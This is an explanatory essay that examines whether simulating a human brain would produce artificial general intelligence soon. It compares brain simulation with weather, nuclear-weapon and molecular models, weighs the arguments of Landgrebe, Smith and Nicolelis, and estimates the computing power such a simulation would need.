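# Does simulating a brain reproduce its intelligence? The brain-simulation argument for near-term artificial general intelligence

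## The argument and the rebuttal, step by step

The brain-simulation argument is meant to show that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI here means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* defines it slightly differently, as general-purpose systems about as intelligent as a human mind, but the difference hardly matters for this argument. Proponents point out that supercomputers already model the weather, exploding nuclear weapons and the motion of molecules. The brain is physical too, they reason, so a computer model of one should arrive soon, and a working model would be intelligent. Critics usually answer that a model of a thing is not the thing.

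### Neurons, spikes and supercomputers

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains roughly 86 billion neurons, according to National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*. A neuron is a cell that takes in signals through branching fibres (dendrites) and sends signals out along another fibre (the axon). Each outgoing signal is a spike, or action potential, which is a brief jump in the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. The jump happens when proteins in the membrane called ion channels open and let charged atoms through. Signals cross from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses, which vary in strength and become stronger or weaker as an animal learns.

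Markram (2012), the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain simulation project in Lausanne, puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion, or a little over a thousand per neuron. Such totals are rough estimates. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) treats 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which implies about 350 trillion in the cortex alone.

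A supercomputer splits a large calculation among thousands of processors that work at the same time. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it completes each second. A teraflop is a trillion FLOP/s, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The IBM Blue Gene on which Blue Brain began had a peak speed of 22.4 teraflops (Markram, 2006). Roadrunner, a later machine at Los Alamos in New Mexico, ran at one petaflop, according to TechRadar's *Building the computer that could halt nuclear armageddon*.

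### The five steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Supercomputers already model the weather, nuclear detonations and the motion of molecules.
2. The brain is a physical system of comparable complexity.
3. So computers can soon model a brain.
4. A running model of a brain would think and act as a brain does.
5. So AGI is near.

Premises 1 and 2 support premise 3, which is itself an intermediate conclusion. Premises 3 and 4 then yield the final conclusion.

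This argument is a reconstruction of a common line of thought. Nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form, but its pieces appear in different places. TechRadar mentions weather simulations, nuclear tests and brain modelling in a single sentence, but only as examples of work too heavy for Roadrunner. Markram is the named author who comes closest. His 2006 article starts from processes that computers could already simulate, among them atomic reactions, the folding of a single protein and the activity of one neuron. His version includes molecules but not weather or nuclear weapons. He wrote that petaflop speeds would make it feasible to simulate networks of neurons, then brain regions and finally the whole brain. He saw "no fundamental obstacle" and expected a cell-by-cell model of the entire brain to take about another decade.

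Markram also held premise 4, at least in conversation. He told Lehrer for *Out of the Blue* (2008), a magazine profile of the project, "If we build this brain right, it will do everything," and predicted that the computer would be talking within ten years. But in the same profile he admitted that he had no idea what would happen once the model grew to full size. He thought that if no conscious computer resulted, the interesting question would be what the model lacked. Premise 4 therefore looks more like a hypothesis for the project to test than something he claimed to know.

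The last step of the argument goes from a simulated brain to AI in general. In a blog post comparing brains with deep learning, Dettmers (2015) writes that people often use brain simulations to predict human-like intelligence, reasoning that it will soon follow brain simulation. He describes this inference in order to question it.

Premise 1 is true, and the argument's critics don't dispute it. Popular Science's *Advanced Supercomputer Models Supplant Real-World Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2011) recounts how the United States turned to supercomputers to study how warheads explode after it stopped live nuclear tests in 1992. Fortune's *The 4 hardest computing problems on Earth* (2013) describes global climate models and molecular dynamics, which drug researchers use to compute how chemicals will behave in the body. But a model can be coarse. The best climate models of that time divided the globe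 into patches of 14 square kilometres, too large to show individual clouds.

### The rebuttal

The simplest rebuttal is that a model of a brain is not a brain, so running one would produce only a description of thinking, just as a simulated storm, in the philosopher John Searle's example, gets nobody wet. The Conversation makes a historical argument, using fire and flight as comparisons, that only in AGI research do people expect a computed model of a natural phenomenon to be indistinguishable from the original, and that science offers no precedent for this.

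This objection is to premise 4, not premises 1 to 3. It relies on premise 1, because its best examples of models that lack the powers of what they model are successful models of storms and explosions. It doesn't depend on how complex the brain is. It is also fully compatible with premise 3, because it would still apply if someone finished a perfect brain model tomorrow.

Without premise 4, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true because AGI could arrive without a model of a brain. The Conversation asks why nobody has tried to build artificial brain tissue from inorganic material.

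Premise 4 also contains two claims, that the model would think and that it would act, and a critic may deny the first without denying the second. Suppose a brain model could draft contracts and prove theorems but had, in some deep sense, no thoughts. It would still count as AGI under a definition based only on the work done. The rebuttal therefore blocks the conclusion only if it shows that the model would fail to do the work.

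It is hard to check whether a brain simulation works. *Markram's Electric Gland* (Conscious Entities, 2015) observes that a simulated heart should pump and a simulated gland should secrete, but it is less obvious what a simulated piece of brain should do. The post suggests that Markram may be settling for electrical activity that is generally brain-like. Building a simulation on an assumption about how the brain works does little to confirm that assumption.

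### Four words for four kinds of copy

Much of the dispute over premise 4 is about which familiar kind of copy a brain model resembles, and everyday speech does not clearly distinguish these kinds.

A *simulation* is a computation whose states people interpret as describing the states of another system over time. In a flight simulator, some numbers stand for altitude and airspeed and change as a real aircraft's would, but the simulator does not fly. An *emulation* is a simulation that copies the target's internal working closely enough to do what the target does. For example, a program that runs old console games on a laptop works out what the console's processor would have done with each instruction, so the original game code runs and the player gets the actual game. Many simulations, including flight simulators, are not emulations. Researchers who hope to copy brains use the word "emulation"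 in this sense. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) uses "whole-brain emulation" to mean a mechanistic simulation at the scale of the whole brain.

*Implementation* is a relation between a computation and a physical object. A pocket calculator implements addition because its circuits go through the steps of adding whatever numbers someone types in. A film of a calculator showing 2 + 2 = 4 has the right digits in the right order but implements nothing, since the same digits would appear whatever anyone pressed. *Duplication*, finally, means making another system with the same organisation and relevant physical make-up as the original. A synthetic diamond, for example, has carbon atoms in the same lattice as a mined diamond and scratches glass for the same reason.

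People who deny premise 4 compare a brain model to the flight simulator. Defenders of the premise compare the model to the console emulator, or they say that thinking is like adding, in that anything that goes through the right steps is doing it, whatever it is made of. A critic who believes that thought depends on the brain's own chemistry could accept that a duplicate brain would think and still deny that any program would.

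Markram's own comparison is awkward for the argument. His 2012 article, written to win support for the much larger Human Brain Project, describes the planned simulation as the most powerful flight simulator ever built, an instrument on which researchers would book time to test drugs and study disease. Such an instrument requires premise 3 but not premise 4, because a model could predict a drug's effects without thinking.

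### A simulated second as proof

People who doubt that a computer model of a brain would have a mind often hear that someone has already simulated a brain. The World of Weird Things post *why simulation is not emulation* complains that readers keep citing a recent simulation of one second of human brain activity as proof that only more computing power is needed. The simulation was probably a run on Japan's K computer. According to Brain Blogger's *Supercomputer Simulates 1% of the Brain* (2014), that run took 40 minutes to compute one second of activity in a network about 1 per cent the size of the brain.

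The blogger replies first that the one-second model left out how the brain is wired, because it was built to find out how much computing power a brain-sized model would need. The second reply is that even a connectome, a full map of which neurons connect to which, would be only a static snapshot. The blogger argues that researchers could use it to describe how pulses travel, but could not run it forward, expose it to new stimuli and expect a mind to start talking to them.

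Both replies are reasonable, but neither quite matches the title. The first shows that the readers' evidence doesn't establish premise 3, because a network without the brain's wiring is a poor model of a brain. The second is about wiring diagrams, which leave out how each neuron responds and how synapses change. A model that included those things would run forward in time. Premise 4 is about this fuller kind of model, and someone could agree with both replies and still believe it. The blogger comes closer to denying premise 4 when he or she remarks that brains don't work like computers.

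Work on fruit flies has also weakened the point about maps. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that researchers completed the connectome of a female fruit fly in 2023, and that models built from it and other connectomes hint that wiring does reveal something about function. Neuroscientists still argue about how much it reveals.

### Disputing the other premises

Someone can reject the argument at premise 2 without any view about whether simulated thinking is thinking. Few people in this debate doubt that the brain is a physical system, so the dispute is mainly over "comparable complexity". The usual support is a count of operations, which the science writer John Horgan sets out in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* If each synapse handles one spike per second and each spike counts as one operation, the brain performs at least a quadrillion operations per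 second, which is in the petaflop range. Horgan objects that the brain may also process information at many levels above and below the synapse, and that nobody knows how it encodes information. If he is right, the count measures the simplified model, and the brain's own complexity remains unknown. The neuroscientist Christof Koch goes further in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), where he calls the brain the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe. His description shows that neuroscientists need not take premise 2 for granted, though it is not a measurement.

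Refuting premise 2 would not refute premise 3, which others support for different reasons. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, bases his case on the growth of computing power and progress in taking real brains apart, not on simulations of weather or warheads. He makes it in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the 2010 article that provoked Horgan. Horgan attacks premise 3 directly, answering that neuroscientists don't know what to put into a simulation and what to leave out. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* makes the narrower criticism that Blue Brain has realistic neurons but lacks a connectome of the cortex to connect them by.

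Markram replied in 2012 that his team would not try to measure all the connections. Instead, it would find the biological rules by which a brain grows and have the computer apply them. In proposing this research plan, he conceded that the wiring data did not exist. In *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, Stiefel and Brooks (2019) judged that no attempt to simulate a complete mammalian brain had come close to explaining even the behaviour of animals.

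The plausibility of premise 3 depends heavily on what counts as a model. Markram estimated in 2006 that the same Blue Gene could run either 100,000 highly detailed neurons or 100 million simple ones, about as many as he thought a mouse brain had. In 2009 Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with simplified neurons, and Markram called it a hoax. Sejnowski saw a trade-off between the two approaches. Simple neurons run faster but may leave out what matters, while the details of realistic ones are nearly endless and mostly unknown. This makes it hard to support premises 3 and 4 with the same model, because a crude model could come soon but there is less reason to expect it to think, and a model faithful enough to make premise 4 attractive is much further off.

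Finally, a person can accept everything in the argument except the word "soon". Premise 3 would then be only that computers will model a brain some day, and the conclusion would be that AGI will arrive at an unknown date. Past forecasts support this doubt. Markram's decade, counted from 2006, ended in 2016. A chart in the 2012 article put a complete rodent brain at 2014 and a complete human brain at 2023. In 2026 Hackaday still judged an entire human brain to be far out of reach, though it thought supercomputers might soon manage a fruit fly's. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a sympathetic account that draws on talks with more than 50 researchers, similarly suggests that emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, with mice and humans to follow later.

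## What makes weather, nuclear weapons and molecules possible to simulate

Premise 2 compares the brain with the weather, nuclear detonations and molecules, and premise 3 relies on that comparison. The comparison helps only if the brain shares whatever makes those three possible to simulate. Each is simulated differently, and the differences affect how well the comparison applies to the brain.

### Weather on a grid

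A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells, stacked in layers around the globe. Each cell holds a few numbers, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. Equations for the motion of fluids, most of which physicists worked out in the nineteenth century, give the rate at which air, heat and moisture pass between neighbouring cells. The computer uses them to calculate the numbers in every cell a few seconds later, then repeats the calculation with the new numbers.

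Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran ICON, a model used for both weather forecasting and climate research, on a global mesh with a spacing of 1.25 kilometres. The model divided the atmosphere into 336 million columns of 90 layers each, or about 30 billion cells, and advanced it in ten-second steps. With the ocean, soil, plants and carbon included, it tracked about 790 billion numbers. On 20,480 processors of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, it simulated 145.7 days for each day of computing. The team measured that speed on runs of only three simulated hours, but it is enough to simulate a decade in a month, according to DKRZ's *Hamburg climate scientists receive international award* (2025).

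A run needs a starting state. The team took the atmosphere's state on 1 January 2020 from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. For the ocean, they first ran a separate simulation, called a spin-up, driven by reanalysed weather at the surface, to bring the water into a realistic state.

A weather model can't directly represent anything smaller than a cell of its grid. A model with 40-kilometre cells therefore uses formulas to estimate the average effect of clouds and other small processes from the conditions in each cell. A model with 1.25-kilometre cells can represent the larger storm clouds directly, but it still needs formulas for droplets and small eddies.

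If modellers halve the grid spacing in all three dimensions, they get eight times as many cells. They must also halve the time step, because air crosses a smaller cell sooner and the calculation breaks down if air crosses too much of the grid in one step. Each halving therefore takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as much computation, so a computer a thousand times faster allows only about two and a half halvings. To compare models, Klocke and colleagues use a factor of 8 per halving, which fits a model whose number of layers stays the same. Their own grids roughly follow this rule. Going from 10 kilometres to 1.25 takes three halvings, which should multiply the work by 512. The finer atmosphere has about 64 times as many cells and a time step 7.5 times shorter, which multiplies the work by 480.

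### Warheads without tests

A program that simulates a nuclear detonation combines equations for how metals and gases flow under enormous pressure, how neutrons split atomic nuclei and how radiation carries heat. Physicists know these laws well, but they know less about how particular materials behave at such pressures and need measurements to find out.

The United States launched its Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1995, three years after live tests ended, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*. Weapons scientists can still compare their simulations with records of more than a thousand earlier explosions and with new laboratory experiments. Brad Wallin, who manages the weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, told SIGNAL Media that his tools include the El Capitan supercomputer and the National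 Ignition Facility, where lasers squeeze and heat tiny capsules of fusion fuel.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes using El Capitan, which reached 1.742 exaflops, for two- and three-dimensional simulations alongside machine-learning tools. The sizes and run lengths of the weapons simulations are mostly secret, so outsiders can't compare them with ICON's. An award citation, Service to America Medals' *Thuc Hoang and the Advanced Simulation and Computing Team*, states that until recently most computers were too rudimentary for the complex processes needed to fully assess the weapons' reliability. So Premise 1 is true of nuclear weapons, but the models were incomplete for most of the programme's history. They were still useful, probably in large part because scientists had real explosions to check them against.

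### Atoms, two femtoseconds at a time

A molecular dynamics program treats each atom as a small ball with a position and a velocity. It calculates the force on every atom from the stretching and bending of its chemical bonds, from electric charges, and from the attraction or repulsion between nearby atoms. It then moves every atom slightly and recalculates the forces. Chemists fit the force formulas to laboratory data and to more exact quantum calculations. For a protein, the starting positions usually come from X-ray or electron-microscope measurements.

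Each step lasts about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). The fastest chemical bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds, so much longer steps would miss the motion. Simulating one microsecond therefore takes about 500 million steps, and many proteins take longer than a microsecond to fold.

### Four conditions, and how the brain meets them

Simulations of weather, nuclear weapons and molecules succeed because scientists know the equations, can measure or closely estimate the starting state, can replace detail below some scale with averages, and can test the results against reality. None of the three meets all four conditions perfectly. The brain doesn't fail all four, but it meets each one less well than they do.

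The equations that govern a brain are only partly known. The atoms in a neuron obey the same physics as the atoms in a drug, and neuroscientists have had good equations for the spike since 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked them out for a squid's nerve fibre. But they have no agreed equations for how all the synapses in a brain change over weeks of learning. Simple models that treat a neuron as adding up weighted inputs work well for many neurons but can fail badly for some, according to a Scientific American comparison of Blue Brain with IBM's project.

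A brain's starting state is even harder to determine. Engineers have drawings of a warhead and can take one apart to see how it has aged. Weather instruments sample only part of the atmosphere, but a model can fill the gaps because neighbouring patches of air tend to be similar. Neighbouring synapses, however, may have very different strengths, and nobody can measure all of them in a living human brain.

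A spin-up might avoid some of this measuring. Markram's plan to grow a brain model from biological rules resembles the way Klocke's team prepared the ocean. But the ocean responds to winds and sunlight, for which records exist. A human brain matures through years of experience, so a simulated brain grown from rules would also need such experience to become an adult one.

The whole comparison depends on averaging. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10 billion billion molecules, and forecasters can replace them with a few numbers because the molecules are interchangeable and most of their individual motions cancel out. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a hot-air balloonist has no use for the position of every atom of gas in the balloon and would only be distracted by so much information.

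Some averaging must be possible in the brain too. Thought can't depend on the exact position of every atom, because people go on thinking even though molecules jostle in the heat, synapses often fail to pass on a spike, and neurons die. But synapses aren't interchangeable the way air molecules are. If a memory consists of the strengths of particular synapses, replacing those strengths with their average would erase it. Horgan complains in Scientific American that neuroscientists don't know what to leave out of a simulation, in other words that nobody has found the scale at which averaging becomes safe.

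Weather forecasters can test their models easily because they find out within days whether a forecast was right, and they have been doing this for decades. Brain researchers can test a model of one neuron in a similar way, by injecting a current into the real neuron and comparing its spikes with the model's. There are fewer useful comparisons for a model of a whole human brain. Solving problems that its builders had never seen would be strong evidence that the model worked. But if it produced nonsense, the error could be in any of about 100 trillion connection strengths, and the builders would have little idea which to check first.

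### Complexity is not one quantity

If "comparable complexity" means comparable size, the comparison depends on what one counts. A brain has about as many atoms as a large bottle of water, and engineers can predict most of what they need to know about water without tracking any of its atoms. If one counts the quantities to track, the brain's 100 trillion synapses are about 130 times as many as ICON's 790 billion numbers, a gap that doesn't seem impossible to close.

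This count doesn't measure how varied the parts are. Klocke and colleagues distinguish between the complexity of covering a wide range of scales and the complexity that biology and chemistry add when a climate model includes carbon. Most of ICON's atmosphere is the same physics repeated 30 billion times. Neurons come in many types, and each neuron has its own shape and connections, so a brain modeller needs many more separate facts, even if the computer could easily store them.

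The molecular comparison looks worst when someone takes it literally. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put the number of particles in a brain at roughly 10^26. That is about right for atoms, since 1.4 kilograms of water contain about 1.4 × 10^26 of them. One second contains 5 × 10^14 steps of two femtoseconds. If each atom costs 1,000 operations per step, which is only a round guess, one simulated second requires:

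10^26 × (5 × 10^14) × 10^3 = 5 × 10^43 operations

A one-exaflop machine, which performs 10^18 operations per second, would need 5 × 10^25 seconds, or about 1.6 × 10^18 years. That is more than 100 million times the age of the universe. The number of operations per atom is a guess, but even at ten the run would take more than 10^16 years.

So the success of molecular dynamics supports premise 3 only if a much coarser level of detail is enough. Each neuron's share of the brain's atoms is about 10^15. If one simple unit that needs 1,000 operations per step could replace them all, and each step could cover a tenth of a millisecond, the same machine would run at roughly the speed of a real brain. This estimate ignores the synapses, and a unit that simple may well leave out something essential. The two calculations differ only because they use different levels of detail, and simulating molecules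 doesn't show which level is right.

### The argument that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith also compare the brain to the weather, but they conclude that AGI is impossible. They argue that brains and weather are both complex systems and that nobody can model such systems adequately.

In an early version of their argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith claimed that there can be no mathematical models of the way people behave in dialogue. They argued that without such models no program could emulate human dialogue, which AGI would have to do. This version now looks weaker. Rapaport grants that ChatGPT arguably gives replies that suit a conversation as a whole, although he denies that it understands them.

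Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, makes the argument more general. In Rapaport's reconstruction, its main steps are these:

1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to build predictive models of complex systems.
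5. So it is impossible to engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, respond differently in different contexts and lack a fixed set of possible states. They contrast these with "logic systems", whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. A logic system may still be very complicated.

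They rely most on the claim that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic system with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5 per cent per round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once goes from 100 dollars to 150 and then to 90. Over a long game, almost every player loses about 5 per cent per round, while a few players win so much that they raise the average.

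Machine learning relies on the assumption that a system will be used on data that resembles the data it learned from. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that past samples don't cover. This is a serious problem for systems that learn only from examples, but less obviously one for brain simulation, whose builders hope to copy the brain's mechanism rather than infer it from samples of behaviour.

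Non-ergodicity alone doesn't prevent simulation. The gamble is non-ergodic, but a few lines of code can simulate it because its rule is known. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, and they may be right. If so, the obstacle is that nobody knows the rules those systems follow.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, which in his strict version would have to be a quantum computer, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If that is true and the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that it would help only someone who already had the equations and starting state for about 10^26 interacting particles and the environment that constantly affects them. They claim that scientists can't get this information,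 not that a complex system's behaviour would be uncomputable if they had it.

This is a strong objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but it is much weaker if averaging works, because the simulation then doesn't need to track individual particles.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith have confused what is logically impossible with what existing mathematics can't do. Mathematicians have proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say that their impossibility is of the same kind, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book, only reasons to think that existing mathematics isn't good enough. Landgrebe and Smith cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined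 calculus either.

He is right about the missing proof, but proponents of the brain-simulation argument need more than that, because they say a brain model will arrive *soon*. If building one requires a kind of mathematics that nobody has invented, premise 3 is doubtful even though the model is logically possible.

Rapaport's objection to demanding perfection helps them more. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not enough for an AGI meant to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that kind of reliability. Human intelligence also covers a range, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within it. Rapaport goes further and suggests that partial models may be necessary, because a mind that tried to consider everything would never act.

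Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument depends on perfection. They say that people don't understand how even a parrot copes with a new situation, and so have no idea how to emulate this, even approximately. This is a better argument than the demand for perfection because it makes the dispute a factual one about how good partial models are and how good they would need to be.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison counts against them, because partial forecasts are good enough for airlines and farmers. In their 2026 essay they also count all of inanimate nature as complex, so every simulation in premise 1 is a partial model of a complex system. Complexity in their sense therefore can't be enough to make models of a system useless.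 They need a further reason why partial models of the brain would fail to be intelligent, and the best candidates are the missing equations and the unknown starting state. They separately claim that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI, which many AI researchers reject.

### Chaos and prediction

Landgrebe and Smith want models that predict what a system will do. Chaos severely limits such predictions for weather, because a tiny difference between two starting states grows until the later states have little in common. Forecasts of particular storms therefore lose their value after about two weeks.

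You can see how this happens on a calculator by taking a number between 0 and 1, multiplying it by one minus itself, multiplying the result by four, and repeating. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and so on. Starting from 0.300001, the sequence is almost the same at first, but the gap between the two roughly doubles each round on average. After about twenty rounds they are unrelated. Knowing the starting number a thousand times more accurately would delay this by only ten rounds.

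But the two sequences still resemble each other in a looser way. Both cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and for any part of that range, nearly every starting number leads to a sequence that spends the same share of its time there in the long run. Neither sequence can be used to predict the other, but the rule can produce both. Similarly, climate researchers expect a model to produce realistic storms about as often as real ones occur, but not to predict where it will rain on a given afternoon ten years from now.

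The writer Timothy B. Lee argued that software will never copy a human brain, and pointed out that weather simulations will never predict where each raindrop falls. A blogger at Weird Things replied that Lee was confusing simulation with prediction. A program can produce coin tosses that are indistinguishable from real ones, even though it doesn't predict any real toss. A copied brain might likewise diverge from the original, as identical twins do, without being a worse copy.

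This seems right for AGI. If a few molecules in someone's brain had been elsewhere at breakfast, she might have had different thoughts by dinner, but she would have been just as intelligent. A simulation can diverge from the path that one brain actually takes and still follow a path that a brain could take. That divergence would matter more to people who want to copy a particular person.

It also weakens another of Landgrebe and Smith's objections to the argument from physics, that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and couldn't forecast an open environment. Both points are true, but they also apply to living people, who manage by responding to what happens. A simulated brain might do the same if it received input from its surroundings as it ran.

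A model of a chaotic system still has to be correct, however. If the multiplier in the calculator example is 3.2 instead of four, the sequence stops wandering and soon alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80. Brains may be similarly sensitive. The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather* describes the critical brain hypothesis, which holds that brains work best at the boundary between order and disorder. Too much disorder would make a brain as useless as one under sedation, and too much order would make it like one having a seizure. If the hypothesis is correct, a model with slightly wrong settings might not follow any path a healthy brain could take.

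### Is the brain computable?

Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist who builds devices that connect brains to machines, makes a more radical claim than Landgrebe and Smith. The Nicolelis Lab says his book with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel refutes the possibility that any Turing machine will ever simulate the human brain's capacities. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, so if they are right, faster computers and better data would not help.

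In an interview with the journalist Kathleen Miles, Nicolelis said that the Church-Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation that a person could, was never meant to apply to nature. He says some natural phenomena aren't computable, and he compares the brain with the weather and the stock market, whose behaviour departs from the equations used to model them. He also argues that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain, because nobody built it and it evolved through a long series of random events without a blueprint.

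Nicolelis is right that the Church-Turing thesis is about calculation, and so it can't prove that a computer could simulate a brain. But this doesn't prove that a computer couldn't. He describes uncomputable functions as things that "cannot be solved analytically", which confuses having no formula with being uncomputable. Mathematicians have no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, yet computers can calculate those paths step by step to high accuracy. A function is uncomputable only if no procedure can give its value for every input, as with whether a program will stop.

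His comparison with the weather has the same weakness. Weather is hard to predict because it is chaotic and instruments miss so much of it, but neither fact makes it uncomputable. The atmosphere has no blueprint either, and researchers simulate it every day. To show that the brain is different, Nicolelis would have to identify something neurons do that no program could approximate closely enough. His example in the interview is the unpredictability of people's thoughts or internet searches. This isn't evidence of such a difference, because the calculator sequence is also unpredictable in practice, and a computer can generate it with three operations per step.

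## How much computing power a brain simulation needs

Published estimates of the computing power needed to run a human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Researchers who make these estimates mostly agree about the brain's anatomy but disagree about the level of detail, meaning the smallest parts that a simulation has to represent. Finer detail takes more computing power because, as with a finer grid in a weather model, there are more parts to update and the time steps must be shorter.

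### Counting spikes

The lowest estimates are versions of the synapse count that Horgan describes. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith builds one from three numbers in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The number of synapses is probably between 10^14 and 10^15. The average rate at which spikes reach each synapse is harder to pin down, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. Carlsmith therefore relies mostly on energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Finally, when a spike arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer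 can model that with one addition. The low estimate is then:

10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 operation = 10^13 FLOP/s

For his high estimate, Carlsmith assumes 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 operations per spike, which gives 10^17 FLOP/s. The extra operations allow for details such as how ion channels at a synapse open and close over about 20 milliseconds.

Many older estimates use the same multiplication but assume faster firing. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004), the computer engineer Steve Furber assumed 10^16 connection events per second and ten instructions for each, or 10^17 instructions per second. Carlsmith points out that agreement between such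 estimates is weak evidence, because if their shared method is wrong, they are all wrong.

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to update every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists how many operations several neuron models need. The simplest, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5 operations per neuron per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations take 1,200. For 100 billion neurons, this comes to 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s with the simplest model and 1.2 × 10^17 with Hodgkin-Huxley.

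### Dendrites, ion channels and chemistry

Both of those neuron models ignore the neuron's shape. In a real neuron, signals that arrive close together on one dendrite can strengthen each other before they reach the cell body. To capture this, modellers divide the dendrites into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. With 10,000 compartments per neuron and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each, the cost is:

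10^11 neurons × 10^4 compartments × (1.2 × 10^6) operations per second = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

An appendix in Sandberg and Bostrom gives 1.2 × 10^18 for the same model, apparently because it treats the operations for one millisecond as those for one second.

Simulating the brain's chemistry takes more computing power. If the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals matter in each compartment, the program has to update about a hundred more quantities per compartment at every step. The table below gives Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating a human brain at its normal speed. The last column shows how long El Capitan, the weapons laboratory's supercomputer, would take to compute one second of brain activity, calculated by dividing their FLOP/s figures by its 1.742 exaflops.

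| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | El Capitan's time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10^18 | 0.6 seconds |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | 10^22 | 1.6 hours |
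| Metabolome | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 66 days |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 1.8 years |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of joined proteins | 10^8 | 10^27 | 18 years |
| Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they are | 10^9 | 10^30 | 18,000 years |
| Single molecules | Each molecule's position and velocity | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 1.8 × 10^17 years |

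These are order-of-magnitude figures, and some don't follow exactly from the numbers behind them. Carlsmith noticed that the spiking-network entry should be 10^19, because it is based on 10^15 connections, ten operations each and a thousand steps per second. At that figure, El Capitan would need about six seconds to simulate one second. The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes the machine always runs at full speed.

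The exascale supercomputers of the mid-2020s are therefore fast enough, or nearly so, to simulate a spiking network the size of a human brain. They are thousands of times too slow for a real-time model with realistic dendrites and ion channels, and millions of times too slow for one that also includes the chemistry.

Nobody knows which row is right. In an informal poll that Sandberg and Bostrom took at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants expected the answer to lie somewhere from the spiking network to the metabolome. The computing power needed for those three rows varies by a factor of ten million. Two participants thought that early emulations might need details of protein complexes or their positions. The poll probably left out many sceptics, because its participants had chosen to attend a workshop on brain emulation.

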